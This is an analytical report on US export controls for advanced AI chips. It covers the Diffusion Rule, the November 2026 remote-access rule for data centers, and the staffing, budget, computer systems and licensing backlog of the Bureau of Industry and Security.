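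BIS responded in January 2025. It put Sophgo on the Entity List and, in its announcement, accused it and other companies of acting "at the behest of Beijing" to advance Chinese chip production. It also published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires foundries to presume that any logic chip made with an advanced process is a controlled AI chip. A foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS trusts the chip's designer, or if an acceptable company packages the chip and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors, too few for a leading AI processor.

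The rule came only three months after the discovery. But the component was already in a Huawei product when outsiders found it, so the gap had existed for longer than that.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published its last major chip rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), five days before leaving office. Earlier rules had restricted chip exports to named places, but the Diffusion Rule required a license for advanced chips everywhere in the world and then exempted the destinations and buyers that BIS considered safe.

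Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a rule under which buyers in 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive chips without a license. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries had a presumption of approval up to a national cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Any customer could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license.

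Large data-center operators could apply for a standing authorization. An American or allied company that got one could build data centers in most of the world if it kept at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries and no more than 7 percent in any one other country. The rule also controlled, for the first time, the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Weights are the learned numbers that make a model work, so anyone who copies them has the model.

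Nvidia, Oracle and the Semiconductor Industry Association attacked the rule in January 2025. They argued that it restricted ordinary commercial computing in friendly countries, that the caps would drive those countries to Chinese suppliers, and that the administration had rushed it without properly consulting the industry. The rule's grouping of countries helped their case, because it left Poland, Switzerland and Israel outside the favored group. The European Commission complained that the rule divided the EU's single market. Microsoft accepted the security standards for data centers but opposed the limits on quantity.

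The rule's defenders, including the officials behind it and the AI company Anthropic, argued first that it would help against smuggling. When only exports to some countries need licenses, smugglers and front companies buy chips in other countries, and BIS keeps adding routes to its list after they have been used. The defenders argued that a worldwide license requirement would end this pattern. It would also keep most of the largest data centers in the United States and allied countries, and give other governments a reason to accept American security standards in return for more chips. Anthropic wanted a stricter exemption for small orders, because a smuggler could split a large purchase into orders small enough to need no license.

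Much of this dispute depends on whether a country refused American chips could have bought Chinese ones instead. Chinese chips were mostly unavailable abroad in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told Congress that June that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mainly for customers in China. The industry's warning about lost markets was therefore weak in the short run, though it may have been right about later years. The practical objection seems stronger, because an agency of about 500 people would have had to ration chips to more than 100 countries, keep a running total for each, and inspect data centers in many of them.

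### A year of non-enforcement

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. But BIS did not formally rescind the rule, and its text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

When BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's "new compliance requirements", exporters had to work out whether an older license requirement still applied. That requirement dated from November 2023 and covered buyers with a parent company in China, wherever the buyers themselves were located. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had moved it into the same paragraph as the rule's new worldwide requirement.

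BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on May 31, 2026, said that genuine data-center operators who otherwise complied with the EAR did not have to stop using chips they already had, "until further notice". National Law Review (2026) warned that industry-wide confusion over the non-enforcement policy could have led companies to break the law by accident, and advised them to re-examine past sales.

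BIS took more than a year to publish this answer of about a page, although the question was about what its own regulation meant and required no new engineering analysis or agreement with allies. Some companies may also have found the ambiguity convenient, since they valued a sale to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary more than a clear rule against it.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

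The replacement for the Diffusion Rule also dealt with a much older gap, which was that export controls did not cover computing power sold over a network. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that such sales were not exports, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent one in Malaysia. National Law Review notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

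BIS released the interim final rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. It formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

**Data centers.** Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if they know that the center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or Country Group D:5 (which includes China). It takes 758 Nvidia H100s (15,832 TPP each) or 334 of the newer B200s (about 36,000 TPP each) to exceed this limit. The limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let a single customer buy each year without a license.

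The exporter must obtain information about how the data center screens its own clients, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before the sale. The control still applies after delivery, so a data center that starts serving Chinese customers above the limit two years later needs a license then. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that renting to a non-Chinese company also counts if that company trains AI models for a Chinese one. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, which rank products or posts for online shops and social media, is exempt if the exporter reports it.

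BIS also announced a new reading of the 2023 requirement, which it said had always covered chips for a data center where a Chinese company was the main remote user, using more than 50 percent of the computing power. Two hypothetical data centers in Japan show how the tests differ. The first has 2,000 H100s and rents 800 of them to a Chinese company. Those 800 are only 40 percent of its capacity but total almost 12.7 million TPP, so the new control applies. The second has 300 H100s and rents 200 to a Chinese company. Those 200 total about 3.2 million TPP, far below the new limit, but they are two-thirds of the center's capacity, so BIS holds that the sale of the chips has needed a license since 2023.

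BIS told companies to voluntarily disclose any violations of the 2023 requirement under this interpretation. National Law Review mocks the claim that the prohibition had been there all along. The exporters' objection is reasonable, because BIS had published the view since 2009 that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR, and its May 2026 guidance did not mention remote users.

Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, in which goods go to users or countries they were not authorized for. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports on its shipments. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

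The rule gives foundries fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not a controlled AI chip if its designer is based in China, certain other countries of concern or one of the five newly controlled countries. Foundries also need a license to send the most capable chips anywhere in the world unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized", a status open only to companies based in certain allied countries or Taiwan. Holland & Knight notes that this excludes Israel, which has many chip designers, so Israeli designers without individual BIS approval face immediate disruption.

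Data centers that were already providing a "significant" amount of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue.

According to National Law Review, the rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a data center inside the United States, because those chips have not been exported. The 12,000,000 limit applies to one data center or to several "linked" ones that pool their work. A company that rented 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites would therefore seem to stay below the limit, as long as it was not the main user of any site. That arrangement would be poor for training one large model but quite good for running many copies of a finished one. The rule also left the performance limits for individual chips unchanged, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets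 Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

### Who wrote the rule, and why it took so long

BIS's press release in *News and Updates* describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, neither of which administers the EAR. Kessler nevertheless issued the rule in his own name. Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce, said it was unprecedented for the bureau to distance itself from its own rule and saw a possible breakdown in coordination between agencies, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*, which retells a South China Morning Post article. It is unclear from the press release how much of the technical drafting BIS's own specialists did.

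The remote-access gap lasted far longer than the others.

| Gap | When it was public | When BIS acted | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with slower links | November 2022, when Nvidia announced the A800 | October 2023 | 11 |
| Foundry orders that ended up with Huawei | October 2024 | January 2025 | 3 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | October 2022, when the chip controls began | November 2026 | 49 |

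For the first part of those 49 months, doubt about BIS's legal authority is a plausible explanation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to cloud computing, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale therefore considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule. But ECRA had not changed in the year before November 2026, so the doubt can't have made a rule impossible. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule had also avoided the problem by limiting how many chips could reach third countries.

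A shortage of staff explains even less of the delay in the 18 months after May 2025, when BIS promised a replacement rule. In that period the bureau wrote rules on foreign-owned chip factories in China, affiliates of companies on the Entity List, civilian firearms, sales of the H200 to China, exports to the United Arab Emirates and gun silencers. Some of these were simpler than a 132-page rule on data centers, but the range of subjects shows that BIS had some choice about what to work on.

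The remaining explanation, for which there is fairly good evidence, is that the administration could not agree on what to do. *Nvidia row*, a New York Times article by Swanson, Krolik and Mozur from November 2026, describes an internal debate over chip sales to Southeast Asian data centers that ran for much of the previous two years. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was the most prominent opponent of strict limits and had recently been advocating a milder version of the rule. On the day the rule was released, President Trump confirmed that Treasury and Commerce had differed over China. According to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, he said that one side wanted to be friendly and the other wanted "a blowup", and called both views acceptable.

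*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites six unnamed sources who say that Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on November 5, and that Lutnick and Kessler resisted it. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations. These accounts mainly concern Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, so they are only indirect evidence about the data-center rule. The Associated Press's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports Bessent's public complaint that "Commerce has the pen", which was also about Megaspeed.

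The timing also suggests a late decision. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 over an affair with a Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of spying for China, and the rule appeared four days later. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to that scandal, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Four days is too short to write 132 pages of export regulations, so much of the text must have existed already. More engineers at BIS would not have gotten the rule published sooner. Reuters reports that while the replacement was pending, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centers used by Chinese AI companies.

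Capacity may still have affected the quality of the rule. The rule does not define the "significant" computing power at which an existing data center must seek a license, though lawyers assume that the 12,000,000 limit applies. WilmerHale adds that BIS does not identify which prohibition these licenses would lift.

### The licensing work it creates

Sales of advanced chips to about 45 countries now need a license regardless of the buyer, up from about 40, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The change is larger than the count suggests because the new countries include some of the largest data center markets outside the United States and China. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS will still presume denial for most sales involving China, and will presume approval for sales to many other controlled countries and the United Arab Emirates. It will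 decide case by case for the five new countries and for data centers serving Chinese customers.

Case-by-case review is the most laborious standard. For the five countries, officers have to weigh the effect on national security and how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS. For a data center serving Chinese companies, they need to know who rents how much, who owns the renters, and which other sites share the work. The rule does not specify what should decide the case, so two officers, or two departments, could look at the same 800 rented chips and reasonably disagree.

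Even several hundred new applications would add little to the roughly 30,500 that BIS handled in 2025, but they would be much harder than average and would fall to the same few people who understand AI chips. Those people will also have to handle monthly shipment reports, chip designers' requests for approved status, notices about recommendation systems, and any admissions of violations under the new reading of the 2023 requirement.

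The transition period gives existing data centers 90 days to obtain their licenses, which is also how long the government has to decide an ordinary application. An operator whose application BIS registered on November 19, the day the rule took effect, could receive its answer on the last permitted day. If the government's count paused for even one question about a customer, the decision could legally come after the operator's deadline. The rule does not specify what happens to a data center that has applied but has no answer by then.

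## Staff, budget and computer systems

The officers who will decide the new data-center licenses work in Export Administration, which had 218 funded posts in fiscal 2024, one more than in fiscal 2013. BIS grew considerably over those years, but nearly all of the growth was in other parts of the bureau.

### Where the growth went

BIS's annual funding rose by about $97 million, or 104 percent (52 percent after inflation), from fiscal 2013 to fiscal 2024, according to GAO's June 2025 audit. Congress provided about 60 percent of the new money in fiscal 2022 and 2023. BIS used it mainly to carry out the Russia controls and to set up an office for communications supply chains.

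| Part of BIS | Funded posts, 2013 | Funded posts, 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Administration | 217 | 218 | +1 |
| Export Enforcement | 171 | 247 | +76 |
| Management, including the supply-chain office | 15 | 120 | +105 |
| Total | 403 | 585 | +182 |

The supply-chain office, formally the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, accounts for 104 of the new posts. It deals with what enters the country, so those posts don't reduce the workload of the staff who license exports.

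Alan Estevez, who headed BIS under President Biden, told Congress in March 2024 that the budget for core export control work had been essentially flat since 2010 after inflation, according to Nextgov's *Export control agency lacks funding and tech to manage its workload* (2024). GAO's figure shows more growth, and the supply-chain office explains only part of the difference. The budget line that includes the office came to about $31 million in fiscal 2024, and without that line the bureau's funding still grew by more than a quarter in real terms from 2013. The starting year also matters, because Congress took back $8.2 million of the bureau's money in 2013. "Flat" describes Export Administration's staffing better than it describes the bureau's budget.

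### Applications per post

BIS processed 24,782 license applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023. That is about 114 applications per funded post in Export Administration in 2013 and 174 in 2023, a rise of just over half.

The ratio is a crude measure of workload. Many people in Export Administration don't review licenses but write rules, investigate imports for the Section 232 tariffs, survey defense suppliers or carry out treaty inspections, so the load on each licensing officer was higher in both years. A funded post may also be empty, as 52 of the bureau's 585 were at the end of fiscal 2024. Applications also differ greatly in difficulty. A sale of ordinary military parts to an ally may be routine, while a chip sale to China can occupy several departments for weeks.

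Some other work decreased. Companies' requests for help classifying products fell by a third between 2013 and 2023, and reviews of which department controls an item fell from 1,203 to 191, but additions to the Entity List rose from 185 to 465. GAO's main objection to BIS's workload figures is that they count tasks but not the time each one takes. Export Administration's workload almost certainly grew, but these figures don't show by how much.

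BIS also took over responsibility for many firearms exports from the State Department but received none of the department's staff or budget for that work, according to CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* (2022). The paper also reports BIS's estimate that the October 2022 chip controls would add at least 1,600 license reviews a year.

### No workforce plan since 2016

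BIS last assessed its staffing needs in 2016. It listed its tasks, how often staff performed each one and how long each took, and it proposed investments in staff for fiscal 2018 through 2022. GAO found no mention of the plan in the bureau's budget requests after fiscal 2017. Officials could not explain what had happened to it because the employees who had worked on it had left.

The bureau told GAO that it sets its needs year by year because "volatility in the fiscal environment" discourages longer forecasts. That is understandable, given that it received $191 million in each of three consecutive years. But annual requests also need a method, and BIS did not show GAO one. It said it had used a staffing model for a March 2024 assessment but did not provide it. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to write a long-term plan, but GAO lists that recommendation and the audit's other three as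 open.

The lack of a method shows in the numbers BIS sent to Congress. In its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), BIS asked for 193 more special agents. Its field agents had an average of 23 cases each (26, according to the summary of the same document), compared with 6 to 10 for agents at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations who do similar work. BIS wrote that the new agents would bring its average down to that range. It had about 150 investigators, so dividing the existing cases among 343 people would leave about 10 each, which is the top of the range without counting any cases the new agents would open.

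BIS also asked to add 19 engineers and scientists to the 33 it had. These staff determine whether a suspect shipment needed a license and testify in court. BIS called 19 the minimum for keeping a similar ratio of technical staff to investigators, which it gave as one to five. But adding 19 technical staff and 193 agents would have produced a ratio of one to nearly seven. Keeping the ratio at one to five would have required adding about 36 technical staff, and a working staffing model would probably have shown this.

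### Who left

The bureau's headcount has fallen by 101 people, or 19 percent, since 2024, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg article in Transport Topics that cites the government's Office of Personnel Management. That implies about 430 people remained, which is consistent with the 533 filled posts at the end of fiscal 2024 implied by GAO's audit.

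The evidence on particular offices is weaker. It comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters used LinkedIn profiles, the bureau's website and interviews with more than 20 people who asked not to be named. By Bloomberg's count, nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 employees had left, including at least 15 licensing officers. Ten of its 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025, and some had been held by three people. The director responsible for semiconductor licensing had left, as had two directors who oversaw the analysis for tariffs on particular industries. Export Administration had no permanent head because the White House had withdrawn its nominee in 2025, and the acting head was about to move to another job.

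Other parts of the bureau lost even larger shares of their staff. The supply-chain office, which had accounted for most of the growth since 2013, lost about half of its roughly 85 people, including its director and deputy director. The International Policy Office, which the Biden administration had set up to work with allies on export controls, had no staff left. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked BIS in her July 2026 letter whether it still sends anyone to Wassenaar and the other multilateral groups. She also asked how many employees had left since January 2025 and how many of their posts BIS had refilled.

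The Commerce Department declined to comment to Bloomberg. A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked after President Trump took office. A White House spokesman did not address the departures directly but said the days of "lackadaisically rubberstamping" decisions were over.

Some employees may well have left for that reason, but nine of the senior officials who departed had served for a decade or more under presidents of both parties, so they had adapted to a change of administration before. The Commerce Department also lost roughly 20 percent of its staff, according to Warren's letter, which cites a separate GAO report on the federal workforce. Losses on the same scale across the department suggest general staff cuts more than a dispute specific to BIS. The bureau loses the same expertise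 whatever an employee's motive for leaving.

If departures contributed to slower licensing in 2025, as Miller & Chevalier suggest, the loss of particular specialists and managers probably mattered more than the overall drop in staff. Even if 43 of Export Administration's 218 employees had left before 2025 began and BIS had replaced none of them, the roughly 30,500 applications it processed that year would have come to about 174 per remaining employee, the same as the figure per post in 2023. Many left during the year or after it, so the average load was lower. Staff shortages may have held down the number processed, but the person familiar with the bureau said that the number of applications also fell, by 15 percent from 2024.

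A semiconductor licensing director knows which earlier cases resemble a new one, what conditions Defense accepted in them, and which of a company's claims about its chip to doubt. New employees learn this mostly from colleagues who already know it. Even before the departures, sometimes only one or two people had such knowledge. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, cites a House committee's finding that BIS had only one Mandarin speaker, later two, and at one point only one employee who could operate the system for publishing rules in the Federal Register.

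### New money for enforcement

The administration has asked Congress for much more money, and Congress has provided some of it.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Posts requested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $223 million | 611 | $191 million |
| 2026 | $303 million | 830 | $235 million |
| 2027 | $450 million | 1,077 | Still a request in July 2026 |

For fiscal 2026, the House Appropriations Committee offered the full $303 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) reports that the final amount was $235 million. That was still a 23 percent increase.

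Most of the increase went to Export Enforcement, which received about $36 million of the additional $44 million. In fiscal 2024 it had a budget of $86 million and 247 posts. In fiscal 2026 it had $122 million and 299 posts, according to *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler's July testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee (Kessler, 2026). The 52 new posts were far fewer than the 226 that BIS had sought.

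As of April 2026, the bureau aimed to have 100 more people in place by July, according to the person familiar with its operations. BIS reports a "major ramp-up" of enforcement personnel in 2026 but gives no number. If the bureau met its July goal and nobody else left, it would be back to about its 2024 size, with more investigators and fewer licensing and policy specialists.

The fiscal 2027 request goes further in the same direction. Export Enforcement would more than double, to 669 posts and $301 million, and its officials stationed abroad would increase from 25 to 65. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, the new staff would include 290 agents. Export Administration would gain 38 engineers and technical experts, but Kessler said they would support enforcement cases. Export Administration would also get another $20 million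 for tariff investigations. The supply-chain office would get no increase, since Kessler expects its workload to remain steady. None of the 408 new posts in his testimony is mainly for reviewing license applications, and Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* reaches the same conclusion about the request.

BIS has a good case for more agents. Kessler testified that its agents have more cases and leads than they can handle, and even on BIS's lower figure they have at least twice as many cases as their counterparts elsewhere. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a weaker argument in April 2026, telling a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). A few large settlements determine each year's penalties, so the total is a poor guide to what one more agent would bring in. Penalties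 rose from $16 million in 2024, far below the enforcement budget, to $324 million in 2025, far above it.

In its budget request for fiscal 2026, BIS proposed a "leaner" Export Administration that would drop unnecessary license requirements and move staff to the riskiest transactions. This could work, because many applications concern routine sales to close allies. But deciding which requirements are unnecessary and rewriting the regulations takes experienced rule-writers, whom the bureau has been losing. The November 2026 rule on data centers also adds some of the hardest cases BIS has ever had to review.

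### How an application moves through the computer systems

The bureau keeps its records in several computer systems that work poorly together. The California company in the earlier example wants to sell 2,000 AI chips to a Malaysian data center whose parent company is in Shenzhen. It applies through SNAP-R (Simplified Network Application Process Redesign), a website that dates from 2006. If the sale is urgent for national security or safety, the company notes this in the additional information box and sends BIS a separate email, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Processing Focusing on National Security, Safety* (2026).

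A licensing officer then works on the application in CUESS (Commerce USXPORTS Exporter Support System), an unclassified system inside BIS. To consult the other departments, BIS sends the file to USXPORTS, a classified Defense Department system. Reviewers at Defense, Energy and State read the file there and enter their recommendations. They normally can't see CUESS, although BIS has given them access at times, such as during the pandemic and long USXPORTS outages.

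BIS keeps classified background material outside both systems, on a classified SharePoint site with searchable documents going back to 2016. They include its reports on the reliability of foreign companies, called Bona Fides Information Reports. Only a limited number of people at the other departments have access, and officials told GAO that giving more of them access takes time. When the departments disagree about an application, BIS circulates relevant material by classified email before they meet.

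Suppose BIS has reported that two directors of the Malaysian data center also run a chip reseller in Shenzhen. BIS doesn't upload its reports to USXPORTS, so an Energy reviewer who opens the application there sees an ordinary file and may not know that the report exists. If she suspects that it does but can't access the site where BIS keeps it, she has to ask BIS or a colleague who has access, which uses up part of Energy's 30 days.

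She would see the report only if Defense or another department objected to the sale, in which case BIS would email it to everyone before the meeting. A reviewer is therefore most likely to miss a report when nothing in the application itself looks suspicious, and a well-prepared front company will submit that kind of application.

BIS writes the reports, so its officer should know about the reseller and can act on the information even if Energy can't. GAO doesn't identify any license that the government granted by mistake because a reviewing department lacked this information. But the law has several departments review an application so that one can catch another's mistakes, and they need the same facts to do that.

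Defense officials told GAO that USXPORTS was supposed to be the official licensing database for every department, but that BIS does not use it that way. BIS acknowledged that no single system holds everything reviewers need. It said it would help to change CUESS so that documents could pass into USXPORTS, and to have a classified portal open to all reviewers. It added that any new functions in USXPORTS itself were up to Defense. A complete fix therefore requires Commerce and Defense to fund compatible changes at about the same time.

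### Attempts to replace the systems

CSIS published the most detailed study of the bureau's technology in December 2022, after interviewing more than 50 officials, executives and technology experts. The government's main database of trade transactions holds tens of billions of records, but parts of it crashed so often that the same search run twice could return different results. The Commerce Department's own data covered only direct exports from the United States, so analysts could not use it to see whether a chip sent to Singapore, for example, later went to China. They relied mainly on Google searches and Excel. CSIS blamed decades of underinvestment and called for $25 million a year for five years to modernize the technology.

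Officials at BIS largely agreed. When a House committee asked Estevez in March 2024 whether he had the modern systems he needed, he answered "an emphatic no". His staff were pulling data by hand to answer the committee's questions. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government relies on outdated manual processes to enforce restrictions*, BIS wrote in a later review of its licensing for Entity List companies that its process for collecting licensing data dated from 2006, relied heavily on manual work and carried a heightened risk of human error.

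BIS requested $3.5 million for fiscal 2025 to begin replacing SNAP-R and the case-management system that its investigators have used since 2008. The bureau's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) describes both systems as "buckling" under the workload and puts the rise in applications since 2006 at over 250 percent. The correct figure is 157 percent, because applications rose from 14,966 to 38,398, or to about two and a half times the earlier number.

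The $3.5 million would have paid for a team, a list of requirements and the start of a design, so working replacements were years away even with full funding. The same request would also have cut about $5.25 million from support for existing computer and telecommunications systems. BIS expected that this cut would prevent it from moving fully to CUESS. BIS also requested $4 million for data analysis tools, so the three changes together would have raised technology spending by only a little over $2 million.

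Congress then held the bureau's budget for fiscal 2025 at the previous year's level. The request for fiscal 2026 contained no increase for computer systems, and Kessler did not mention the systems in his testimony on the fiscal 2027 budget. Exporters were still filing through SNAP-R in 2026. In the main text of its annual report for fiscal 2025, BIS does not mention a replacement for either SNAP-R or the investigators' system. It has made smaller improvements, including new functions in its internal licensing database and, in March 2025, a website where companies file declarations with the supply-chain office.

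*H.R. 4920*, a House bill from August 2025, would require BIS to replace its main systems with a single environment by fiscal 2030 if Congress provides the money, according to Congress Docket.

### Could better tools replace missing staff?

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that BIS needs better technology more than anything else. CSIS estimated that relatively modest investments could make analysts 5 to 10 times as productive. If that is right, better software would be a much cheaper way to increase the bureau's capacity than hiring.

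Faster searching alone would make enforcement officers at most five times as productive, which is the bottom of the range CSIS estimates. One person interviewed for the CSIS paper said that officers spend 80 percent of their time looking for data and 20 percent analyzing it, and that a better system would reverse those shares. At the current shares, a ten-hour investigation consists of eight hours of searching and two of analysis. If those two hours of analysis became 80 percent of the total, the investigation would take two and a half hours, a fourfold gain. If searching took no time at all, it would still take two hours, a fivefold gain. A tenfold gain would require much faster analysis too.

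BIS made a similar promise for the $4 million of data tools in its 2025 request. It said the tools would cut a typical search for companies of interest and their shipments from an average of 59 hours to about two. In the same ten-hour example, a speed-up of that size would make the officer a little over four times as productive. BIS did not explain how it measured the 59 hours, and CSIS does not show how it calculated its range. The CSIS estimate also calls for some caution because Accrete AI, an artificial intelligence company, helped fund the paper, though the interviews support the basic complaint about the systems.

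The estimate may also be too low for current tools. In 2022, CSIS described software that matches names, addresses and phone numbers across databases, which could show an analyst that a supposed tractor maker shares a phone number with a supplier to the Russian military. Current AI models can also read company filings in Chinese, compare them with an application and draft an assessment, which would shorten the analysis as well as the search. Good tools could probably do the work of many additional analysts in finding front companies.

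The case is much weaker for other jobs. Finding more front companies creates more work for the agents who investigate them, so CSIS wanted 48 more enforcement staff in addition to the software. Engineers at BIS testify as expert witnesses in criminal cases, and policy staff persuade the Dutch or Japanese government to adopt matching controls. Software could help them prepare, but it can't replace them in court or in talks with other governments.

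License decisions fall somewhere in between. Software could check an application for missing documents, find earlier decisions on similar sales and warn an officer that a Chinese company has just bought the customer. It could not determine whether the government should accept the risk of 800 rented chips in Malaysia. Faster software also doesn't always lead to faster decisions. People familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that Kessler has a computer system that speeds up his own checks of applications and lets him block any license. That speed also makes it practical to add another check to nearly every application.

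Better tools would cost little compared with the other plans. The $25 million a year that CSIS proposed is about 12 percent of the increase that BIS requested for fiscal 2027. But an AI model with access only to CUESS would miss the report on the Malaysian data center for the same reason as the Energy reviewer, so BIS and Defense would first have to connect their classified and unclassified records.

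## Processing times and the backlog of 2025 and 2026

BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, a fifth fewer than in fiscal 2023, and its average processing time rose from 38 days to 62. Many exporters faced long delays in 2025 and 2026, but the official averages are poor evidence of them, because most of the rise came before 2025 and the averages exclude applications that BIS has not yet decided. Critics of the second Trump administration often cite the 2025 figures as proof that licensing broke down.

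### The official figures

| Period | Applications processed | Average time | Applications pending (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | 40,765 | 37 days | 4,100 |
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 38 days | 3,950 |
| Calendar 2024 | about 40,700 (inferred) | 60 days | 6,700 |
| Calendar 2025 | about 30,500 | 62 days | 5,200 |

The fiscal 2022 figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2022*, and the averages for 2024 and 2025 from BIS's report for fiscal 2025. The fiscal 2025 report does not give the number of licenses processed in 2024, but two people familiar with the data told Bloomberg that the number fell by roughly 25 percent in 2025, according to Transport Topics. That would put the 2024 total at about 40,700. Others report a fall of 20 percent, but they compare 2025 with 2023, which probably explains the difference.

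If the 60-day average for 2024 is right, 22 of the 24 extra days came before President Trump returned to office. Senator Warren's July 2026 letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published, compares 2025 with 2023 and omits 2024. So does *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026), a survey by the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China.

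Outsiders can't easily check the 2024 figure. ECRA requires a report on each fiscal year, including license processing times, by December 31, according to PolicyRisk's *§4824 Annual Report to Congress*. BIS had still not published its fiscal 2025 report in April 2026, and in July Warren was still asking for its fiscal 2024 report. But other evidence also suggests that licensing slowed before 2025. JD Supra's *Week Four in Trade* (2025) said that in February 2025 processing times were already long and the licensing office was short of staff.

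A change in the mix of applications may also have raised the average processing time. In 2024 BIS dropped many defense-related license requirements for Australia and the United Kingdom. In March 2025 a Commerce official said applications for the two countries had fallen significantly, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing Impact of Reduced Licensing Requirements for Australia, UK, Official Says* (2025). If BIS would have approved most of the missing applications quickly, their absence would raise the average even if no other application took longer.

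The chip industry's figure is higher than the official one. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade group of US chip companies, found from its members' data that licenses for chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, a period that included a pause in BIS licensing. Bloomberg compared this with the 38-day average for 2023, but that average covered all goods, and nearly half of the applications in fiscal 2023 were for firearms or for military items that had moved from the State Department's list. A person familiar with the bureau's operations also told Bloomberg that chips bound for allies need a license only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist, so the applications in the SIA's data were probably harder cases than most.

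Applications for China had long been slower. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, told Congress that they took about 77 days in fiscal 2022, compared with about 40 for all applications, according to the South China Morning Post. By early 2025, an application to export a chip to Japan was taking about as long as the average China application had in fiscal 2022.

### How many applications were waiting

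When applications arrive about as fast as BIS finishes them, the number pending equals the number finished per day multiplied by the average wait. In fiscal 2023 BIS finished about 104 applications a day and took an average of 38 days each, so about 3,950 were pending. In 2025 it finished about 84 a day and took 62 days, which gives about 5,200. On this estimate, almost a third more applications were pending in 2025 than in fiscal 2023.

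The same calculation gives about 6,700 for 2024, which would mean that the queue shrank in 2025. That is hard to believe because Reuters reported on August 1, 2025, that thousands of applications were stalled, and one US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades, according to Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025).

The calculation probably fails for 2025 because BIS received more applications than it processed. The person familiar with the bureau, who was defending it, told Bloomberg that the number of applications fell by 15 percent from 2024. If BIS processed as many applications as it received in 2024, then in 2025 it received about 34,600 and processed only 30,500, so the queue grew by about 4,100. If the number processed fell by 20 percent from 2024 instead of 25, the queue grew by about 1,900. Both estimates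 are rough because they rely on percentages from anonymous sources.

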